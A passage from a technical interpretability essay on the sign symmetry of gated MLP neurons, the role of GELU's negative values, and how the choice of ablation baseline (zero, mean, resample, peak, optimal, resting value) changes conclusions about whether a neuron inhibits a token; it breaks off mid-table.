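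Training doesn't favour either orientation. Random starting weights usually come from a distribution that is symmetric about zero, so a neuron is equally likely to start in either orientation. The loss is the same for both, and the gradients for the reversed weights are the original gradients with the opposite sign, so the two versions remain mirror images throughout training. If a gated neuron ends up with large activations of only one sign, that sign should be negative about half the time.

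The size of an activation is partly arbitrary too. Doubling a neuron's up weights and halving its output vector doubles every activation but doesn't change what the neuron writes. An activation of −6 in one neuron can therefore have less effect than −2 in another, if the second neuron's output vector is much longer.

### What changes and what stays the same

We can test a claim about a gated neuron by reversing the neuron. If the claim becomes false, it was only about how the model's weights happen to be stored, not about the model itself.

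| Quantity | After reversing the up weights and output vector |
|---|---|
| Gate value | Same |
| Up value | Opposite sign |
| Activation and resting value | Opposite sign |
| Vector the neuron writes | Same |
| Cosine of up and output vectors | Same |
| Cosine of gate and up vectors | Opposite sign |
| Cosine of gate and output vectors | Opposite sign |
| Tokens the output vector favours | Become the tokens it disfavours |
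| Effect on any logit | Same |

The working definition of inhibition passes this check because it depends on the neuron's departure from rest multiplied by its output vector, and the two change sign together.

The sign of the gate's cosine with either of the other vectors carries no information on its own, but whether the two signs agree does. The reversal flips both signs, so it does not change whether they agree.

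The skew test that separated prediction neurons from suppression neurons in GPT-2 is not reliable by itself in gated models. Reversing a gated neuron flips the sign of its output vector's effect on every token. The skew therefore changes sign while the kurtosis stays the same, and a "suppression neuron" becomes a "prediction neuron" even though the model behaves identically. This doesn't happen in GPT-2 because its neurons are ungated. In a gated model, the label means little until we know the sign of the neuron's activations.

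Gerstner and Schütze give examples of this in OLMo-7B. Neuron 10972 of layer 30 promotes "when" through negative activations, for example after "at" in a sentence where "once" seems to be the next word. Neuron 4180 of layer 29, which they chose as the clearest suppression neuron, promotes "there", most strongly after "here or".

### Why plain neurons are different

Plain neurons do not have this symmetry. The normal distribution is symmetric, so $\Phi(-z) = 1 - \Phi(z)$, and therefore

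$$\mathrm{GELU}(-z) = -z\,(1 - \Phi(z)) = \mathrm{GELU}(z) - z$$

The same rule holds for SiLU, because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. Reversing a plain neuron's input weights and bias therefore changes what it writes by $-z\,w_{\text{out}}$, a term linear in the neuron's input. Reversing the output vector as well does not restore the original output. At a pre-activation of 2, a plain GELU neuron writes 1.95 times its output vector, and the fully reversed neuron writes 0.05 times the original output vector. At −2, the original neuron writes −0.05 times that vector and the reversed neuron writes −1.95 times it.

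The orientation of a plain neuron's input weights has consequences because standard transformers have no trainable linear map from each layer's input to its output. Such a map could absorb the linear term, which would make the orientation a convention too. The residual connection adds the layer's input to its output, but its weights are fixed, so it cannot absorb the term.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides an example of those consequences in a transformer most of whose weights are zero. Neuron 2461 in layer 1 has an average pre-activation of −2.0 on a corpus of simple stories. Speech verbs such as "announced" and "whispered" raise the pre-activation to as much as 3.9, while "is" and "are" lower it to as little as −7.2. After GELU, the activation is about 3.9 on the strongest speech verb, −0.05 at the average pre-activation and practically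 zero on the most negative "is". GELU therefore almost removes a difference of more than five units on the negative side. Reversing the neuron would turn it into a detector of "is" and "are" that hardly responds to speech verbs.

The same rule explains why the sign of the gate value is meaningful in a gated neuron. Flipping the sign of the gate weights subtracts the product of the gate and up values from the activation, and no other sign change in the neuron compensates for this.

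### One neuron, published both ways round

Gerstner and Schütze have described the "again" neuron, neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, in two publications, with opposite signs. In the first, from 2025, the output vector points away from "again", and the gate and up vectors have a cosine of −0.72. On a token like "once", where "again" could follow, the gate value is slightly negative, the up value is positive and the activation is negative. In the second, the output vector points towards "again", and the gate and up vectors are highly similar. On the same kind of text, the gate value is still negative, but the up value is now negative and the activation is positive.

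The two accounts differ by exactly the reversal derived above. In both, the gate value has the same sign, the cosine between the up and output vectors is negative, and the neuron makes "again" more likely. The second account uses preprocessed weights, which probably explains the change of orientation.

That second account introduced GLUScope, a tool for looking at gated neurons. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and sorted each neuron's activations by the signs of the gate and up values. They recorded how often each of the four combinations occurred and kept the 16 strongest examples of each. For the "again" neuron they found the following:

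| Gate value | Up value | Activation | Share of tokens | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, up to 3.48 | Small | No obvious pattern |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, down to −5.12 | 67.7% | Next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | Small | No obvious pattern |
| Negative | Negative | Positive, up to 1.58 | 17.3% | "again" is often a plausible next word |

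The two combinations marked "small" together make up about 15% of tokens. Gerstner and Schütze had expected the activation to be positive most of the time because the gate and up weight vectors are so similar, but it was negative on at least two thirds of tokens. So even when we know a neuron's orientation, we may not be able to predict from its weights which sign its activations usually have.

Reversing the neuron swaps the first row with the second and the third with the fourth, but it never moves a text from an open-gate row to a closed-gate one. Sorting texts by both signs therefore gives the same four groups in either orientation, and only their names change.

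### Neurons that write mostly one way

The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a simpler case, because it has only negative activations when its gate is open. If we reversed it, it would have positive activations on the same texts and an output vector that points towards "John", and nobody would call it inhibitory.

The neuron can still have positive activations, but they require a closed gate and a negative up value. SiLU never falls below −0.28, so these positive activations can't exceed 0.28 times the size of the up value. A list of the neuron's highest activations would therefore contain only texts on which its gate was closed. This is a good reason to look at the most negative activations too before deciding what a gated neuron does.

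Shone and Dunlap also examined whether the vectors that neurons write have stable meanings. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. These results support describing a neuron by what it writes. But they concern what the vector represents, and a neuron that reliably writes "less John" would also have a stable meaning.

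*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts such as the months of the year, contains another example. Neuron 1712 responds to even numbers. Its gate vector reads equally from the two quantities that the model has to add. Its up value is mostly negative and depends only slightly on those quantities, so it works much like a constant negative multiplier. The information about parity is in the gate, and the minus sign on the activation adds nothing to it.

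One reason a neuron might write mostly one way is what Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. Its gate and up vectors can be at right angles and still both resemble a third direction. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron with these gate and up vectors has a large positive activation only when the stream contains both, so it detects (1, 1) more selectively than either vector alone would. If training happens to produce (0, −1) as the up vector instead, and reverses the output vector to match, the neuron does the same double check, but its activation is negative when the stream contains both (1, 0) and (0, 1). In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found that a neuron's largest activation of one sign was often much larger than its largest of the other, and that the larger one was often easier to interpret.

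### Describing each sign separately

Some neurons make substantial use of both signs, so it makes sense to describe their two poles separately. Reversing a neuron's orientation only swaps the names of its poles, so a count over all poles is the same either way.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. If negative activations were just what a neuron does when it has nothing to respond to, we would expect far more poles to have no identifiable job.

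Cammarata explains that the figures are rough because they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about voyages in general. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the analysis tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In smaller samples restricted to strong activations, Cammarata puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures at about 97%.

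Tigges and colleagues' finding that most of a neuron's influence lies at the two ends of its activation range is also consistent with sign being only a direction of writing. Reversing a neuron turns its 97th percentile into its 3rd, so the finding holds in either orientation. It also implies that strongly negative activations affect the model, which would be odd if negative meant "off".

Splitting by the sign of the activation deals with orientation, but one pole can still mix open-gate and closed-gate behaviour. The positive pole of the "again" neuron includes texts where gate and up are both positive and texts where both are negative (the first and last rows of the table above), and the two groups have nothing obvious in common. Activations reach 3.48 in the first row but only 1.58 in the last, so a description based on the strongest examples would miss "again" altogether.

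An experiment in *Neuron Persona Library* treats a neuron's sign as a direction of writing. Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" twice for each of its 442,368 MLP neurons, once with the neuron's output vector added to the residual stream and once with it subtracted. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, with the vector for neuron 271 of layer 7 added, it replied that it was a smallpox virus.

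Here "up" and "down" are purely conventions, since reversing a neuron would swap its two replies. But the experiment shows the effect of a vector when the experimenter adds it, rather than when the neuron writes it. The first push was 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector, with weaker pushes if the reply was incoherent. It also bypassed the gate, so it could write in a direction that the neuron itself rarely or never writes in strongly. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when only the batch of prompts changed.

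### Treating GELU as a ReLU

The argument so far covers large negative activations in gated neurons. For small ones, sceptics can appeal to an older assumption that a GELU neuron is so similar to a ReLU neuron that its negative values don't matter. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia models for neurons that represent particular features, such as the language of a text or a person's occupation. They describe GELU as a "pointwise rectifying nonlinearity", and Gerstner and Schütze quote them as calling it "essentially the same activation as a ReLU". But Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues left the question open and said they would be excited to see case studies of mechanisms that involve the negative values.

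The assumption was reasonable for their purposes, because Pythia has plain neurons and a researcher looking for texts that strongly activate a neuron loses little by ignoring values between −0.17 and zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel had drawn the contrast more sharply when they introduced GELU, describing it as weighting inputs by magnitude, whereas ReLU gates them by sign.

*Bug or Feature²* (2026) provides more recent support. It reports what happened when networks trained with GELU switched to ReLU and then had one further pass through their training data:

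| Network | Accuracy with GELU | Accuracy after switching to ReLU | Share of activations at zero after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 51.49% | 51.55% | 70% |
| ResNet | 94.03% | 93.05% | 58% |
| MaxViT-Tiny | 70.30% | 70.15% | 74% |

Switching from GELU to ReLU changed the share of negative pre-activations by no more than seven percentage points. *Bug or Feature²* argues that this is because training with GELU had already pushed many pre-activations so far below zero that their outputs were tiny, and ReLU only rounded them to zero.

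This shows that these networks can do without their negative values after some retraining. It is weaker evidence that the values had no function before retraining, because other weights could have changed to compensate. ResNet and MaxViT are image-recognition networks, and language models may use their neurons differently.

The assumption is much less safe in gated neurons, where the up value can multiply SiLU's small negative output into something large. The "again" neuron reaches 1.58 with its gate closed. Since SiLU's negative output is never larger than 0.28 in size, the up value must have been −5.7 or lower. With ReLU in place of SiLU, the activation would have been zero, and the neuron would have added nothing to "again" in the contexts where its role is easiest to see. Gerstner and Schütze present this as the first demonstration that negative values of SiLU can be crucial to how transformers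 work. One neuron is not enough to support that claim, particularly as "again" was already a highly ranked candidate in these texts. But it does show that we can't assume a gated neuron is inactive just because its gate is closed.

### Claims that the reversal leaves standing

The symmetry refutes any claim about a gated neuron that rests only on the sign of its activation or only on which tokens its output vector promotes. It does not affect claims that compare what a neuron writes with what it reads, so a depletion neuron is still a depletion neuron after the reversal.

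Oh and colleagues measured the inner product of the activation's gradient and the output vector. Reversing a gated neuron changes the sign of both, so their inner product also stays the same. This doesn't apply to the plain GELU models, whose neurons can't be reversed.

A gated neuron removes or reinforces its own up direction depending on the sign of its gate value and the sign of the cosine between its up and output vectors, and the reversal changes neither sign.

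Orientation also can't explain why one neuron has different signs on different texts. Whether we call an activation positive or negative is arbitrary, but once we have chosen, a change of sign means that the neuron writes in the opposite direction. For example, the gate of the "when" neuron in OLMo-7B opens if the stream does not favour "when". The neuron then raises "when" if the stream favours other words to do with time, and lowers it further if not. Reversing the neuron swaps the signs of the activations in these two groups of texts, but the neuron still lowers "when" in the second.

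Whether such a neuron inhibits the word depends on what it usually does. The "again" neuron subtracts "again" on about two thirds of tokens, so if it subtracts less than usual on a text, it may count as raising the word under the working definition.

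## Which baseline a neuron's activity is measured from

The working definition of inhibition measures a neuron's activity from its resting value, but many experiments measure it from zero. The difference between these baselines is often small, but it can make a neuron that only promotes a word appear to suppress that word.

### A neuron that only promotes

Consider a plain GELU neuron with a pre-activation of −0.75 on 98% of tokens and 3 on the other 2%, where the text contains whatever it responds to. Its activation is −0.17 on the first group and 3.00 on the second, so its mean is about −0.107. Each unit of activation adds 2 to the logit of a token, A. If we ignore the final normalisation and any reaction by later layers (which can make up for part of an ablation), replacing the activation changes A's logit by twice the difference between the new value and the old one:

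| Replacement value | Change in A on ordinary tokens | Change in A where the neuron responds | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +0.34 | −5.99 | +0.21 |
| Mean (−0.107) | +0.13 | −6.21 | 0 |
| Resting value (−0.17) | 0 | −6.33 | −0.13 |

The neuron responds on only 2% of tokens, where it adds 6.33 to A's logit, and it never pushes A below its usual level. Zero ablation nevertheless raises A on the other 98% of tokens, and also on average, so someone who averaged over a corpus would wrongly call this a suppression neuron. Mean ablation also raises A on the tokens where the neuron isn't responding, by a little over a third as much. The average effect of mean ablation on a logit is zero for any neuron, so it is uninformative. Only ablating to the resting value has no effect on tokens where the neuron isn't responding.

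Zero ablation can also hide inhibition. Suppose another neuron usually has an activation of 1, adds 2 to A per unit of activation, and falls to 0 on a few texts. On those texts A is 2 lower than usual, which counts as inhibition under the working definition. Zero ablation changes nothing there because the activation is already zero.

Mean ablation has a similar problem with neurons that are often active. Suppose a neuron subtracts 2 from A per unit of activation, and its activation is 0 on half of all tokens, 1 on a fifth and 3 on the rest, for a mean of 1.1. Where the activation is 1, the neuron lowers A by 2 compared with an activation of 0. But replacing that 1 with the mean lowers A by a further 0.2, as if the neuron had been promoting A.

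Two baselines give effects of opposite sign only if the neuron's actual activation lies between them. At an activation of 3, all three baselines in the table give effects of the same sign, and their sizes differ by about 5%. Almost any baseline therefore leads to the same conclusion about a strong activation, but conclusions about GELU's small negative values depend entirely on which baseline is used.

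### Moving the constant into the bias

We can remove the offset from a layer of plain neurons without changing what the model computes. Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$, $a_{0,i}$ its resting value, $w_i$ its output vector and $b$ the layer's output bias. Then

$$\sum_i a_i w_i + b \;=\; \sum_i (a_i - a_{0,i})\,w_i \;+\; \Big(b + \sum_i a_{0,i}\,w_i\Big)$$

The right-hand side subtracts each neuron's resting value from its activation and adds the removed constants back in a new bias. A layer that had no bias now has one.

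Zero-ablating the example neuron on ordinary tokens raises A by 0.34 in the original layer but does nothing in the rewritten layer, where its activation is already zero. Because the two layers have the same output on every input, the 0.34 reflects only where the model stores a constant. Rewriting the layer this way is a check on claims about plain neurons, much as reversing the weights is for gated ones. Mean, resample and resting-value ablation all pass this check because their replacement values shift along with the activations.

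Engineers use the same rewriting to make models faster. A computer can skip the multiplication for any activation that is exactly zero, so rounding small activations to zero saves computation. Chua, Pan and Jain (2024), in *Post-Training Statistical Calibration for Higher Activation Sparsity*, found that GELU outputs in Falcon-7B cluster around a nonzero value, especially in the deeper layers. They estimated this value for each layer, subtracted it from every activation, and moved the constant into the bias before rounding small values to zero.

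With a 1% relative drop in task performance allowed, the subtraction raised the share of GELU outputs that could be rounded off from 30.5% to 50.3% in Falcon-7B and from 12.7% to 57.4% in MPT-7B. In effect, it replaced activations near the peak of the activation distribution with the peak value, while the older method replaced activations near zero with zero. The subtraction used one value for a whole layer, so these gains may understate what a separate resting value for each neuron would achieve.

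### The linear leak of a gated neuron

A gated neuron at rest doesn't leave a constant, because its gate multiplies an up value that varies with the text. Let $g$ be the gate value, $u$ the up value and $c$ the value of $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ when the gate is at rest. What the neuron writes splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u\,w_{\text{out}} \;=\; \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(g) - c\big)\,u\,w_{\text{out}} \;+\; c\,u\,w_{\text{out}}$$

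The first term is zero when the gate is at its resting value. The second term is present whatever the gate's current value, and it is linear in the normalised residual stream because $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$. If the gate rests near −1.28, where SiLU is lowest, $c$ is about −0.28, and the second term always adds −0.28 times the neuron's up value times its output vector.

Suppose each unit of activation again adds 2 to A, and the gate is at rest on two tokens. On the first, the up value is 2 and the leak lowers A by 1.1. On the second, the up value is −2 and the leak raises A by 1.1. If the up values average zero over the corpus and the gate is nearly always at rest, the neuron's mean activation is close to zero, so mean ablation removes the leak, just as zero ablation does. Under either ablation, the neuron appears to suppress A on the first token and promote it on the second, although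 the gate is at rest on both. An experimenter can avoid this by setting only the gate's output to $c$ and leaving the up value alone, which changes nothing on either token.

Mean ablation works better when the up value hardly varies. For example, the up value of the even-number neuron in Llama acts much like a constant negative multiplier, so the neuron's leak would also be close to constant.

A gated neuron's activations can be centred on zero even when its gate's output is not. Chua and colleagues found the activations of gated neurons already centred on zero, so they didn't shift them. In *RoShift*, Song, Seo and colleagues (2026) looked at the gate's output before it multiplies the up value and found it centred away from zero. Both findings can be true, because the product is centred on zero if the up value is equally often positive and negative.

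Song and colleagues took the median of each neuron's gate output, $c_i$, as its resting value and found that these medians vary little from one sample of text to another. Summed over a layer, the leaks amount to one fixed matrix multiplying the normalised stream:

$$\sum_i c_i\,(w_{\text{up},i} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out},i} \;=\; Cx, \qquad C = \sum_i c_i\,w_{\text{out},i}\,w_{\text{up},i}^{\top}$$

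Song and colleagues computed $C$ in advance, subtracted the medians from the gate outputs, skipped the neurons whose shifted gate outputs were closest to zero, and added $Cx$ back at the end. On Llama-3.1-8B, they compared this with skipping the neurons whose original gate outputs were closest to zero. The intact model averaged 63.87% on 11 benchmarks. With half of the computation skipped, the average fell to 52.44% without the shift and 58.59% with it. With 60% skipped, it fell to 41.28% and 51.79%, respectively. Both versions also skipped computation in other parts of the model, so not all of the remaining loss comes from the neurons. They computed $Cx$ in full because skipping part of it reduced accuracy too much for the time it saved, which suggests that $Cx$ matters to the model.

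The size of a neuron's leak depends on its gate's resting value. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) reports gate values averaged over text in four layers of each of two gated models. The median neuron's average ranged across layers from −4.14 to −0.37 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from −0.21 to −0.07 in TinyLlama-1.1B. At these four values, SiLU is between −0.15 and −0.03, so many neurons leak less than 0.28 times the up value.

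Whether a leak counts as inhibition depends on the question being asked. Unlike a constant, a leak responds to the input, and it may explain why neurons in the first layers of OLMo-1B look enriching by their weights but depleting on real text. If the question is what a neuron does when its gate detects something, the leak belongs to the baseline, and the experimenter should hold the gate at rest while the up value varies. But if the question is whether the layer removes some direction from the stream, leaving out the leak would give the wrong answer. In that case, it makes more sense to study $C$ as a whole than to divide it among thousands of neurons. Together, the resting gates give the layer a linear map from its input to its output, which the architecture doesn't otherwise provide.

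### What a constant can do for later layers

A constant can also be useful because it acts as a bias term. If earlier layers add the same vector at every position, the weighted sum of every later neuron includes a fixed amount, the dot product of its input weights with that vector. In a model whose gates and normalisation have no bias parameters, this is the only way to give a gate a threshold other than zero.

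Tuomi averaged the normalised stream over text and found such a constant in most of the models examined. Phi-2's bias parameters supply 41% to 47% of the constant. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, TinyLlama and SmolLM2, biases supply none of it, so attention and MLP blocks have to compute all of it. When Tuomi removed the stream's component along the average direction at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of positions with an open gate rose by 30 percentage points. Removing the same amount along a random direction had almost no effect.

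The resting values of MLP neurons could supply part of this constant, though attention seems to be the steadier source. In Phi-2, the average outputs of both attention and MLP blocks point partly along the shared direction. At layer 10, the constant part accounted for 45% of the mean square of the attention block's output along that direction, but only 0.3% of the MLP block's. These figures are for whole blocks, not individual neurons.

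If a neuron's offset helps hold later gates shut, it does so on every text, which doesn't count as inhibition under the working definition. Zeroing the neuron would still lower those gates' thresholds. The effect of zeroing one neuron is probably tiny, but zeroing thousands at once could open later gates and damage the model for reasons unrelated to what the neurons detect. Moving the constant offsets into the bias, or replacing each plain neuron's activation with its resting value, leaves the thresholds unchanged.

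### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation measures the effect of deleting a neuron along with its constant offset. This is the right test before pruning a model, because pruning removes both, but it doesn't separate the effect of losing the neuron's response from the effect of losing its offset. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation, on the grounds that zero is "an arbitrary value to the model".

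*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) used both methods to find the parts of a model that a task needs. Zero ablation was too aggressive, and the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. This is probably because zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later components inputs unlike those they normally receive.

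Zero ablation remains common. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose average activation rises with how story-like a text is. They found 2,534 in GPT-2 Small, 3,470 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,157 in Llama-3.1-8B. They set each model's group to zero and left mean and resample ablation for future work. The resulting increase in loss correlated with how story-like the text was, at 0.65 to 0.84. Zeroing the same number of random neurons gave correlations near zero.

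The random control makes it unlikely that removing just any large set of offsets would have this effect, although Liu and colleagues didn't match the random neurons by layer or by the size of their contributions. Zero may have been a good enough baseline for their purpose of finding neurons that matter for stories, but it would be a poor one for finding the direction of a neuron's effect. A neuron with an activation of −0.17 on most texts and −0.05 on stories would pass their selection test, but zeroing it would change its output most on texts that aren't stories.

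Mean ablation keeps a plain neuron's average contribution and removes the variation around it. Its weakness is that the mean depends on the texts used to compute it. Over a general corpus, the example neuron's mean is −0.107, close to rest. Over prompts in which half the tokens contain what the neuron responds to, the mean is 1.41, and mean ablation raises A by 3.2 on an ordinary token. Researchers often average over prompts built for the task they are studying, where the neurons of interest are active unusually often.

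Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another text chosen at random, so every replacement is a value the neuron actually takes. In the example, 98% of draws leave an ordinary token unchanged and 2% raise A by 6.33. The average change is 0.13, as with mean ablation, but the median change is zero. For a plain neuron that rests on most tokens, the median over many draws gives the same result as using the resting value as the baseline, without having to estimate that value first.

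An experimenter can also clamp only the negative pre-activations to zero, as Kong and colleagues did. In the example, this has the same effect as zero ablation on ordinary tokens and no effect on the other tokens.

### Peak ablation

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed a replacement value very close to the idea of a resting activation. They suppose that a neuron has a default activation, typically zero, when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving it away from this default adds noise to the residual stream. To find the default, they sort the neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the bin with the most activations. For the example neuron, this gives −0.17.

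They tested the method on the values inside attention heads, just before the output projection, and not on MLP neurons. An MLP neuron's activation function favours positive values, which they thought would complicate the analysis. They replaced a random half of these attention neurons and measured how often the model's top prediction was right:

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT (images) |
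|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.05% | 60.05% | 73.04% | 80.32% |
| Peak | 44.54% | 51.30% | 52.55% | 47.72% |
| Mean | 42.39% | 49.71% | 51.10% | 48.65% |
| Zero | 41.77% | 48.03% | 48.69% | 48.65% |
| Resample | 25.97–29.90% | 17.93–27.01% | 16.10–24.83% | 39.29% |

Peak ablation did the least damage in all three language models. Its advantage is clear in Mistral, but in OPT it is no larger than the variation between random choices of neurons, and in the image model there is none. When Pochinkov and colleagues replaced 90% of the neurons in RoBERTa, zero ablation did better than peak ablation, with 11.20% accuracy against 6.37%. One would expect small differences here because most attention neurons are centred on zero. Resampling did poorly partly because the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels, whereas resample ablation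 normally uses ordinary inputs.

GELU neurons should show a larger difference because they often rest away from zero, and the gains that Chua and colleagues got by shifting GELU outputs are consistent with this. But a peak in the activation histogram is harder to interpret for a GELU neuron. The GELU curve is nearly flat around an input of −0.75, so a wide range of pre-activations gives nearly the same output. If a neuron's pre-activations are spread evenly between −2 and 0, about three in ten of its activations fall within 0.02 of −0.17, so the histogram has a peak even though the pre-activations have no typical value.

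Some neurons also have activation distributions with two peaks, and choosing the taller one as the baseline may be arbitrary. In a gated neuron, the product can peak at zero while the gate leaks, so peak ablation of the product removes the leak, as mean ablation does.

### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) look for the constant replacement value that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. They start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

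They reason that an ablation does damage by deleting information about the input, and may do more by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. The replacement value might make the model treat the text as a different text, or conflict with the rest of the network in a way that never happened in training. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information because their replacement values don't depend on the input, so any difference in damage between them must come from spoofing.

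No method of this kind can do less damage than the best constant. If the replacement is random, its expected damage is an average over the constants it might draw, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best of them.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated attention heads and whole MLP blocks one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from the inserted value rather than the missing information.

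The choice of ablation method also changes which components seem important. Li and Janson compared each method with a reference that replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names. This removes the relevant information and leaves most of the rest. Optimal ablation ranked the components most similarly to this reference, with a correlation of 0.907. Mean ablation and resampling both reached about 0.83, and zero ablation reached 0.590.

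Circuits, the small sets of connections that can perform a task by themselves, showed a similar pattern. When all but 1,000 connections were ablated, the best circuit's error was 62% lower under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling.

These ratios may not carry over to single neurons. Zeroing an MLP block removes the combined offset of thousands of neurons, which is a large constant, while zeroing one neuron removes only a small offset.

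Optimal ablation also has a weakness as a test for inhibition, because the best constant can be far from rest. Suppose that in the intact model, A has a probability of 1 in 10,000 on ordinary tokens and 50% where the example neuron responds. If we measure damage by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the best constant is about 2.0, much nearer to 3 than to −0.17. This is because raising the logit of a very unlikely token does little harm, while lowering A's logit where A is likely does much more. With the neuron fixed at 2.0, A's logit is 4.4 higher than usual on ordinary tokens, so the neuron would look like a much stronger suppressor of A than it does under zero ablation.

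Optimal ablation is therefore good for measuring how much a model depends on a component, but not for finding the direction of a neuron's effect. The best baseline for finding direction is the neuron's resting value or, in a gated neuron, the gate's resting output. Repeating the test with zero and the mean as baselines is still worthwhile, because a change of sign shows that the claim depends on the baseline.

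### Activation bias and training

If offsets are only a by-product of the activation function's shape, a model should train about as well without them. Peng, Zheng and Liu (2026) tested something close to this in *Rethinking Activation Functions*. They define activation bias as the mean of an activation function's output. At the start of training, pre-activations are spread evenly around zero, and GELU shrinks the negative ones much more than the positive ones, so its mean output is positive (about 0.115 with their initial weights).

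The first experiment used a small residual network of MLP blocks without attention. A fixed "teacher" network provided the correct outputs, and two "student" networks learned to reproduce them. The students had the same starting weights and training data, but one subtracted a constant from every activation so that the initial mean was zero. The unshifted student learned faster at first, but the shifted student reached a lower final loss, even though the teacher used unshifted activations.

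Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose that only the output weights are learning, the loss is the squared error, and all activations have the same mean $\mu$. If we subtract $b$ from each activation, the curvature of the loss depends on

$$\Sigma + (\mu - b)^2\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The second term makes the loss steeper in one direction, where the output weights of all neurons change together. It vanishes when $b = \mu$. In the experiments, the shifted student's loss was indeed much flatter throughout training.

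A fixed shift wasn't enough in larger models, because the mean differs between layers and changes during training. Peng and colleagues instead subtracted, on each input, the current average over all the neurons in the layer. After 300,000 training steps, GPT-2 Small with this shift had a loss about 0.01 lower than the unshifted version, and its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 1% lower. The unshifted version had an early advantage in the small networks, but not in GPT-2. An image classifier, ViT-Base, learned more slowly at first with the shift but finished with higher accuracy. Peng and colleagues don't conclude that a mean of zero is always best.

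Activation bias in this sense is an average over a layer, not the resting value of a neuron, and it can be positive while many neurons rest at −0.17. It can also vary with the input. In an image-reconstruction network, Peng and colleagues kept only the average over the 512 channels at each location and still recovered recognisable pictures early in training, which would have been impossible if that average were constant.

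The results show that models can learn slightly better without a shared average, so they don't need one. This is weaker evidence about the offsets of individual neurons. Subtracting the average of the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 Small layer removes one of 3,072 dimensions, so a neuron in the shifted model can still rest well below zero if others rest above zero.

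## Whether a silent neuron is pushed down or merely not driven

A plain GELU neuron with a pre-activation of −1 is nearly silent, with an activation of −0.16. That −1 could be the sum of +4 from one part of the network and −5 from another, which would mean that something in the text was driving the neuron strongly and something else stopped it. It could also come entirely from a bias of −1. Only the first case is inhibition, but the neuron writes the same vector in both, so we can't distinguish them by looking at its activation or ablating it. We have to break the pre-activation into the contributions that sum to it.

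### Splitting a pre-activation

The residual stream is the token's embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added to it. If we hold the normalisation's divisor $s$ at its value on the text in question, the pre-activation is a sum as well:

$$z = b + \frac{1}{s}\Big(w\cdot e + \sum_h w\cdot o_h + \sum_j a_j\,(w\cdot w_{\text{out},j})\Big)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the neuron's input weights and bias, $e$ is the embedding, $o_h$ is the output of attention head $h$, and $a_j$ and $w_{\text{out},j}$ are the activation and output vector of an earlier neuron $j$. Biases in earlier layers add one more term of the same kind. The product $w\cdot w_{\text{out},j}$, called a virtual weight, is the same on every text. If neuron $j$ is gated, reversing it flips the signs of both its activation and its virtual weight, so its contribution stays the same.

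*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also holds the attention patterns fixed, meaning the share that each head takes from each position. This splits a head's contribution into parts from individual earlier tokens. The units are learned features rather than neurons. The computed influence of one unit on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later.

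Both simplifications can mislead. Removing a large contribution changes $s$, which rescales everything except the neuron's own bias. This can change the sign of the pre-activation only if the neuron has a bias. Fixing the attention patterns hides more, because it misses inhibition that acts through attention heads. Suppose a neuron switches off an attention head, as neuron 3594 does in GPT-2, and the head would have supplied +4 to some later neuron. The later neuron stays silent because of the first neuron, but no negative contribution appears in its sum.

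A gated neuron sums input contributions separately for its gate value and its up value. It can be silent because its gate is closed or because its up value is near zero. An up value of zero may result from contributions that cancel, such as +4 and −4.

### Where each contribution starts from

Each contribution in the formula is measured from zero, as if the alternative were for that part of the network to write nothing. This has the same drawback as zero ablation. Consider a neuron without a bias that receives three contributions:

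| Source | This text | Ordinary text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | +4 | 0 | +4 |
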